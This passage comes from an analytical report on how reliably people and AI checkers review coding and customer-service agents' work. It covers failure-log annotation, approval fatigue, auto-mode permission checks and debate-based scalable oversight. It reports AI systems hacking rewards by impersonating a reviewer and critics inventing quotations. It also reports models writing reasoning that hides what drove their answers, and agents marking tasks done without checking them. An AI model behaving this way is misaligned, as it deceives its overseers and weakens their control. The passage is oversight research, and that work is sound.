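For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people examined each failed run of a coding agent. Any two of them agreed on the category of the mistake 52.4% of the time. With chance agreement of about 23%, this gives a kappa of 0.38:

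(0.524 − 0.23) ÷ (1 − 0.23) = 0.38

The annotators agreed on which step caused the failure 66.7% of the time. Two people would rarely pick the same step from a long log by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost as high, at 0.67. The annotators had suggestions from AI models, which may have raised their agreement.

Clearer instructions seem to help people agree on how to classify agents' failures. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) classified failures by type, stage, the ability involved, and whether the agent or something outside it was responsible. In a trial round, agreement between annotators (kappa) was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because they interpreted borderline cases differently. After the researchers refined the rules, two people working independently reached a kappa of 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the label and the source. The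 cases came from research papers and public software discussions, so these scores measure agreement on descriptions of failures, not on raw logs.

A clear starting point may also help annotators agree. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) worked backwards from the failed test, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the problem. They reached a kappa of 0.73 on the step where the trouble began. However, they had also written the paper, so they presumably knew the method well.

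### Disputed labels in TRAIL

Researchers also use human labels to score AI systems that look for mistakes in logs, so errors in those labels matter. *TRAIL* (2025) is a collection of logs in which four people with experience of software and debugging marked 841 errors. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, found several kinds of problem with the labels:

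- In one log, an agent repeatedly sent a faulty command to scroll down a page. The annotators sometimes attributed the error to the model that wrote the command and sometimes to the tool that received it.
- Two categories, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", overlap so much that annotators gave both labels to a single mistake.
- Some written justifications contradicted the part of the log that they described.

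Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that evaluates AI systems, and were promoting their own method. On TRAIL's coding logs, 86.0% of the errors the method reported were in places that the annotators had marked, compared with 7.0% when the same AI model read each log as a whole. The difference suggests that checking a log piece by piece helps a great deal, but the score relies on labels that Madvil and colleagues criticise, and it doesn't count errors that the method missed.

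### No comparison of routine and unusual cases

None of these studies compares logs of routine decisions with logs of exceptions. *TRAIL* comes closest, because it distinguishes common errors from rare ones. Badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions made up 42% of the errors, while failures of outside services were rare but could be catastrophic. But this distinction doesn't separate routine cases from unusual ones, because both kinds of error can occur in either.

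*LongRCA Bench* compares logs by length, and all six automated methods did best on the shortest group. If agents take more steps to handle exceptions than routine work, the logs of those exceptions may be harder to check. But the longer logs came from a different mix of tasks, so length may not be why the methods did worse on them.

The prediction that records are weaker for exceptions remains untested, but the retailer could test it with a fairly simple direct comparison. It could take routine and unusual requests that its agent had handled, match them for length, and give the logs to two managers working separately. For each type of request, it could then count how often a necessary fact was missing and how often the managers reached the same verdict.

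### Twenty-four altered evidence files

If logs take people too long to read, a company might give them to an AI reviewer. Zhang, Huang and Qiu tested this on the files of router readings that their system used to decide whether a job was complete. They took six sound files and made four altered versions of each, every one with a single visible defect:

- a reading that was out of date
- output from a command that was not among those declared for the job
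- a reading that a later one contradicted
- a summary from monitoring software presented as a router's own output

The system's existing automatic checks passed all 24 altered files because they had no rules for the four defects the researchers had introduced. Two AI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, then judged every file three times without knowing which ones were altered. Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones every time. A simple program that the researchers had written beforehand to look for the four defects accepted the six sound files and rejected the other 24.

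The two models were consistently wrong about the altered files, even though they agreed with each other and gave the same answers every time. A manager might be wrongly reassured by that consistency.

The program did better because the people who wrote it knew which defects to look for, so the result supports writing a rule for any defect that a company can define. But the program would probably miss a fifth kind of defect, which it has no rule for. An AI reviewer could in principle catch it, since it doesn't need a separate rule for each defect, but these reviewers missed defects that were plainly visible. A defect that nobody had foreseen could therefore get past both the program and the reviewer.

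The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen. All four defects were easy to define, and the files covered only six network tasks. Neither model is among the strongest available now, and a better one might detect more. Zhang, Huang and Qiu say that a proper test would need unfamiliar evidence labelled by independent people.

Some rules can catch problems without anticipating what the evidence will show. In another experiment, the researchers used 27 files whose readings looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, replaced the genuine record, or predated a fault in the network. A method that checked only the content accepted all 27, while automatic checks on where and when the system had taken each reading rejected them all. The retailer could similarly require that a photograph of damage belong to the right order and date from after delivery. That rule would work even for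 a new kind of damage, although it would not reveal who caused it.

### Work that ends without a check

A log can also show that nobody checked the agent's work. Khan and Kumar K S divided their 45 sessions into episodes, each running from one instruction by the developer to the next. The agent changed code in 893 episodes. The researchers estimate that in 23.4% of those (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%), the agent made no independent check after its last edit.

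The agent also kept a to-do list. It marked 322 items complete after making an edit, but for 186 of them (57.8%) it ran no check between the edit and the mark. A manager who relied on the list would have overestimated how much the agent had checked.

Even the unverified share was hard to measure. The researchers' first rules for recognising a check put it at 42.1%, because the rules missed some of the ways the agent tested its work. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks, and the agent more often just ran the program it had changed. The final rules gave 25.1%, which the researchers lowered to 23.4% after inspecting samples by hand.

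The true share of untested work could be lower, because the developer may have tested some changes outside the agent, where the log couldn't record those tests. However, "verified" means only that a check ran, so an episode that ended with a failed test would still count as verified. The sessions also came from one developer at Intel using one product, and other teams may work differently.

The developer or the agent could probably have tested many of these changes. The study also doesn't separate routine changes from unusual ones, so it can't show whether agents skip more checks on the unusual ones.

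### Whether written reasons can be trusted

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can include this text. It is the most useful part of the log if it reflects what drove the decision. Otherwise, it misleads readers more than anything else in the log.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence for and against the view that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In several experiments, researchers put a hint in a question and found that models often used the hint without mentioning it. A model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. But the reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task, as a person may need to write down the steps of a long calculation.

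Newer models depend less on written working. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could certainly divide the price of three suitcases without writing the calculation down, then write a different justification. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Institute, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

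AI companies report similar changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that its reasoning remains readable and informative. None of the three publishes all five measures that Davies and Bearman recommend, which include how faithful the reasoning is. Companies may also withhold the full reasoning, partly because competitors could train their own models on it, so a customer's log might not contain it.

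Reasoning can also mislead a reader who lacks the rest of the record. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1% of its reasoning on one set of documents, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. This looks responsible to anyone who doesn't know the model was told to follow the source. GPT-4o, an older model, more often departed from the source without mentioning it. When models explicitly reasoned that they should be faithful, they nearly always were.

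None of this research compares reasoning about exceptions with reasoning about routine cases. But a company can test what influences its agent without relying on the agent's explanation. If the log contains everything the agent saw, the retailer can rerun the suitcase request with one detail changed, such as the customer's tone. If polite versions of the request repeatedly get $80 and rude ones $40, tone is affecting the refund, whatever reasons the agent gives. The test works even for a request that has come up only once. It would be hard to do with an employee, who would remember the first answer.

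## How well people review rare and difficult decisions

A reviewer with a complete log and a clear rule can still approve a bad decision. Mistakes may be so rare that she has stopped expecting them, she may be out of practice, or the case may require knowledge she never had. The first two problems can also make people review easy decisions badly, so evidence of poor review doesn't show that people review exceptions worse than routine cases.

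### When mistakes are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

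Specialists doing their normal work also seem to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, to a hospital's breast cancer screening. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12% of the same cancers.

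All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so lack of knowledge can't explain those seven misses. But the study session differed from a working day in other ways, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because doctors should try harder when they believe a real patient depends on them.

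A reviewer who misses rare targets may be seeing less, or may be demanding more evidence before she reports anything. Signal detection theory separates the two:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real targets that a person reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that she reports. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher criterion means she needs more evidence before she raises an alarm.

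*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a higher "criterion"), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and that the true average shift is smaller.

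In the mammogram study, the false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the study session. The formulas give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists demanded more evidence at work. Their sensitivity also appears lower in the clinic, at 1.4 compared with 1.8, but the difference in false alarm rates used to calculate it could be due to chance.

The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people were told after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because repeated confirmation that nothing was there led them to expect nothing. A refund manager rarely gets such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how much she would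 miss.

### Rare mistakes and rare cases

These experiments varied how often the target appeared, and a reviewer is looking for mistakes rather than exceptions. Suppose again that the retailer's agent gets 3% of its 350 easy requests wrong and 30% of its 150 hard ones. Mistakes are rarer among the easy requests, so if a manager reviews the two groups separately, the prevalence effect predicts that she will miss a larger share of the mistakes in the easy group, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

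More mistakes could still go undetected on the hard requests. If the manager missed 30% of the roughly 10 mistakes on easy requests, the radiologists' miss rate in the clinic, about three would get through. If she missed 12% of the 45 mistakes on hard requests, their miss rate in the study session, about five would get through. This assumes she could recognise every mistake if she were alert enough, which is doubtful for hard requests.

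A particular kind of mistake can also be rare even when mistakes in general are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players searched luggage for 78 types of illegal item. They found 92% of the items whose type appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those whose type appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players also had less practice at recognising the rarest types. A manager who has learnt to look for overpayments might overlook the one refund a year that goes to a stranger's bank card.

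### When reviewers lose practice

Bainbridge's argument about fading skills implies that people who get used to AI should do worse without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this at four Polish clinics, where doctors examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen, and ran it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

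Before the AI was introduced, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The fall remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

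The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the clinics' workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may only have changed their habits. Allan Tucker notes that the department went through other major changes during the study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and differences between patients as possible explanations. The review found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

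A more recent trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

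| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly from before AI to after it. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but almost none of the gain remained after they stopped, once the researchers accounted for which doctor had carried out each examination. The trial doesn't rule out some loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and the trial's measure excludes small adenomas, which the Polish study counted. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations, but it studied only six doctors.

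These doctors kept examining patients themselves, but refund staff would get much less practice, so they might lose more skill. The colonoscopy studies can't show how much more, and don't show whether doctors got worse at recognising unusual growths in particular.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent wears down the attention and judgement that supervision requires. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. The evidence it cites includes early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of how hard it is to stay engaged while an agent works. Neither measures whether people catch fewer of an agent's mistakes after supervising it for a year.

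### When a case is beyond the reviewer's knowledge

Rest and practice don't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge the case. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

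When they reviewed the result, they often took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Critics of AI agents fear that people will trust them on unfamiliar subjects. One developer said they usually had to trust the model when using an unfamiliar code library. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit". In a log, this would count as a thorough review, although the developer admitted they weren't able to judge Go code. A third developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, but two agents can make the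 same mistake.

The interviews also include counterevidence. Developers reviewed changes to old, interconnected company software more strictly than prototypes, and sometimes more strictly than if a colleague had written the changes. One said they read and approved every line because other people's decisions depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Such software has many peculiarities that an agent may not know about, and the developers who work on it every day are the most likely to notice when the agent gets one wrong.

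Specialists can therefore be most useful on unusual cases. At the manufacturer that Strong and Miller studied, an experienced order processor could judge a request for priority that an outsider would have marked as a violation. But specialists lose this advantage when a case goes beyond what they know. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts also rely too much on AI when they are slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new language.

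How well a company reviews an exception may thus depend on which reviewer gets it. To find out how much this matters, the retailer could have specialists and general staff review the same agent decisions, some routine and some unusual, without telling them the known answers. Sending unusual decisions to specialists would be worth the cost if their lead were larger on those decisions, but not if both groups did little better than chance.

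Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on developers' own accounts of what they did. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 used agents regularly and worked at well-resourced companies. Less experienced people may take more shortcuts.

### Approval fatigue

A coding agent that asks permission before each risky action can make dozens of requests in one session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97%.

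A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of the requested actions were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to disagree with it. People may find a plan easier to judge than a technical command because they know what they want the agent to achieve. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, even though they approve fewer actions one by one.

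Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation measured. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The company then checked the same commands with auto mode, in which an AI system decides whether to allow an action. Working back from the published totals gives this breakdown:

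| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers rejected only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so a second check by such testers would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

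Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could the prevalence effect, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. Neither explains why testers failed to reject most dangerous commands even at the beginning. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared because nothing of their own was at risk.

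Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because another AI model judged the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

### Whether automated checks recognise unfamiliar dangers

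Auto mode did much better than people on dangers its developers had thought to include. Whether it would also do better on unfamiliar dangers depends partly on how it checks each action. An AI system reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It compares the action with more than 20 kinds of forbidden behaviour, such as deleting large amounts of stored data, and then considers whether the user authorised it.

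An earlier test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic found them in sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards. The checker allowed 17% of them, or about nine, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Because every action in the test had been refused or flagged, the result can't show how the checker handles harmful actions that went unnoticed.

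In most of the failures the company examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily given it permission to overwrite the project's history. The checker has to judge what the user meant, and similar judgements make exceptions difficult for customer service agents.

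Cursor faced the same shortage of serious cases when it built its checker. Gomes and McPeak started with about 12 hours of the company's own coding sessions, which gave them 6,122 labelled examples after they removed duplicates. The worst actions were too rare in normal use, so they wrote artificial cases in which an agent might read secrets or alter live customer data. The checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses. They found that if the checker allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, its instructions were usually too vague.

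Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the closest thing to a test on unfamiliar dangers. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve auto mode, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. But Apollo devised both sets, so the unseen attacks may have been new examples of familiar kinds of danger.

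Another test, which Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, is weak evidence that auto mode protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in material they read. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models without it, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

These systems also look for dangerous actions, and a wrong action isn't always dangerous. If an agent refunds $80 for one suitcase from a set when the right amount was $40, it destroys nothing and leaks no secrets, so a checker of this kind would have no reason to block the refund. The tests on Claude Code and Cursor therefore provide little evidence about decisions whose only fault is poor judgement.

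Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people missed 86% of the dangerous commands in an experiment. An engineer who reviews one important change on a system she knows is in a much better position to catch a mistake than a tester facing the fiftieth request of the day.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers take breaks, move between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest that a reviewer record her own decision before she sees the agent's. In the suitcase example, a manager who had already worked out $40 would be less likely to accept the agent's $80 just because its explanation sounded reasonable. Recording a decision first takes more time, though, and they acknowledge that people may dislike tools that make them think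 harder.

They argue that better explanations and logs may not be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read an explanation carefully, and the explanation itself can pull her towards the agent's view. This is a reason to design the reviewer's job as well as the software, but it doesn't show that every proposed measure works.

Another proposal is to plant known errors among an agent's decisions and see whether reviewers catch them. This would measure reviewers' attention and could make them expect mistakes more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that many attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have had little success. But Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people readier to report the rare ones that followed. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could add known cases to everyday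 screening to check its quality. A company that did the same would be monitoring its staff closely, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers might use the results to judge people's performance.

Planted errors also need a known right answer. The retailer could plant a $240 refund for one broken suitcase, which no manager would defend, but it couldn't plant the $80 refund, because it doesn't know whether that was a mistake. A manager could therefore catch every planted error and still be unable to judge cases like the $80 refund.

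## Whether AI help lets weaker reviewers check stronger agents

A manager who can't judge the suitcase refund alone might be able to with help from a second AI system. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, and hope they will let a weaker reviewer judge a stronger AI system's work. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. If the methods work on cases without rules, the weak checking of exceptions could be temporary.

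### How researchers test the methods

In most experiments, researchers choose questions whose answers they know and recruit reviewers who lack the expertise or information to answer them reliably. The reviewers answer with help from a stronger AI system that is sometimes wrong, and the researchers compare the reviewers' accuracy with and without that help.

Bowman and colleagues tested a very simple kind of help, letting people chat with an unreliable model before answering questions. People did much better than they had alone, and better than the model. But they may not have been able to tell when the model was wrong. Suppose each question has four options, the model gets 70% right, and a person knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. She would score 40% alone. If she accepts the model's answers instead of guessing, she would score 76% (20% + 80% × 70%) without checking any of them.

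In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and concluded that this strategy may explain part of the gain on factual questions. People who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to get those questions right. The strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the reviewer knows.

Many experiments compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for whichever answer the researchers assign, and half of those answers are wrong. A reviewer who always agreed with this adviser would score 50%. In everyday use, an agent might be right 90% of the time, so a reviewer who approved everything would score 90%. A method can therefore beat the single adviser and still be worse than trusting the agent. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose instead measuring how much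 a method favours an honest AI system over a deceptive one.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers, responding to each other for a fixed number of rounds, and then the reviewer picks a winner. Developers can also use the verdict as a reward in training. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose.

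In the suitcase example, one copy would defend the $80 refund as a third of the price. The other could reply that the customer would then have paid only $160 for two suitcases that cost $200 on their own. The manager may not have thought of this, but she can confirm it from the price list.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories, each with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story but the reviewers couldn't, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

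| Reviewers | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI reviewers that could read the story themselves scored 92.5%, so debate only partly made up for not being able to read it. People's confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were right. AI reviewers became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was.

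Khan and colleagues point out that without the verified quotations, a debater could have invented a story in which its answer was correct.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested questions in mathematics, logic and science where the reviewer saw everything the debaters saw. All the reviewers were AI models. They did better with debate than with a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer on all nine sets of questions. But when nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker reviewers little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest of the four did better without it. A manager who can read the whole suitcase file is more like a reviewer who sees everything than like someone who hasn't read the story.

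When a single adviser chose its own answer, reviewers believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, they noticed wrong answers much more often, although they also rejected more right ones. Average accuracy doesn't show this trade-off. A hospital might welcome it, because rechecking a safe discharge does less harm than approving a dangerous one.

### Wrong beliefs and persuasive tricks

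*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on scientific developments that few of them would know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

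Debate therefore corrected some wrong beliefs, but people who read the debates did only slightly better than chance. With about 90 people in this group, the 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve the results.

Confidence predicted accuracy less well here than in the story experiment. When people were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, and only 27.6% of judgements were that confident.

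The debates had very different effects on AI reviewers:

| AI reviewer | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so a debate had more chances to mislead them than to help them. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the stronger models released since then might produce different results.

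Style can also influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective puzzles with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive trick: repeating an early piece of information to anchor the reader, writing more, using jargon, or arguing with logical fallacies. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

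Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that changed at least one AI reviewer's verdict, so typical arguments of these kinds might have less effect. They also didn't test debates in which both sides used the tricks, where the effects might cancel out. But if such tricks win debates, a model trained to win will probably learn to use them.

### AI-written critiques

Asking an AI system to criticise an answer takes less computation than running a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, reducing the share of wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique produced nearly all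 of the gain, and further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit.

The critic helped only when it was better than the reviewer at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the reviewer checked its critiques. If a critic reports that a program fails on an empty list, for example, the reviewer can work through that case. In the two combinations where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the reviewer, and the reviewer did much less checking when it had a critique. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. To find out whether its critic is better than its managers, a company would also need to compare them on cases with known answers.

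Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

Critiques may be more useful in training, when a model has many chances to learn what its reviewer will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learnt to win approval by inserting comments that impersonated the reviewer instead of solving the problem. It did this in almost every answer 60% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

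Adding a critic, which earned a reward when the reviewer rejected the solution, kept the reviewer reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The critic learnt to exploit the reviewer too. In early trials it won nearly every time by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited their length. Against a weaker reviewer it invented quotations. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) shows that once a model has learnt to exploit an AI reviewer, it can satisfy the reviewer with little effort. At one stage of training, a reviewer accepted 97% of the wrong mathematics answers that were unfinished.

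### Breaking a task into parts

A question that is too hard for a reviewer may contain parts that she can check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker reviewer can verify. According to the paper, this demands less of the reviewer than judging which side argued better. In the suitcase example, the advisers might agree on everything except whether the customer should keep the discount for buying a set. The manager would still have to answer that question, but it is much shorter than the original one.

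Dividing a task can also hide an error. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. One of these claims is false. An honest opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, so the opponent can't tell the reviewer which claim is wrong.

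Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true instead of identifying the false one. An opponent who gave each of the 1,000 parts a 0.1% chance of being false would expect one error among them without knowing where it was. The solution is theoretical, and few business disputes divide into parts whose probabilities anyone could estimate so precisely.

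Developers can also check an AI system's work step by step. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports good results in mathematics, where each step can have its own right answer. It also notes that steps in open-ended agent work often lack such answers.

Even when every step of a solution is correct, the model may not have done the work the problem called for. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines science problems that models solve with shortcuts, such as finding a number by repeated trial instead of doing the analysis that the question was meant to test. Only about 42% of the solutions that an ordinary step checker flagged actually used a shortcut. Among AI reviewers told to look for shortcuts, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Reviewers also missed shortcuts on problems that were too hard for them to solve.

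### Training a strong model on a weaker one's answers

Another method uses the weaker model as a teacher. The weak model answers a set of questions, and researchers train the strong model on those answers, then compare it with a strong model trained on the correct answers. They hope the strong model will infer the intended task and outperform its teacher.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that a strong model's results varied widely with the kind of error in its teachers' answers, even when those answers were equally accurate. When the errors were random, the strong model often kept improving because it didn't learn them. When they came from a real weak model, it often improved at first and then began to copy them.

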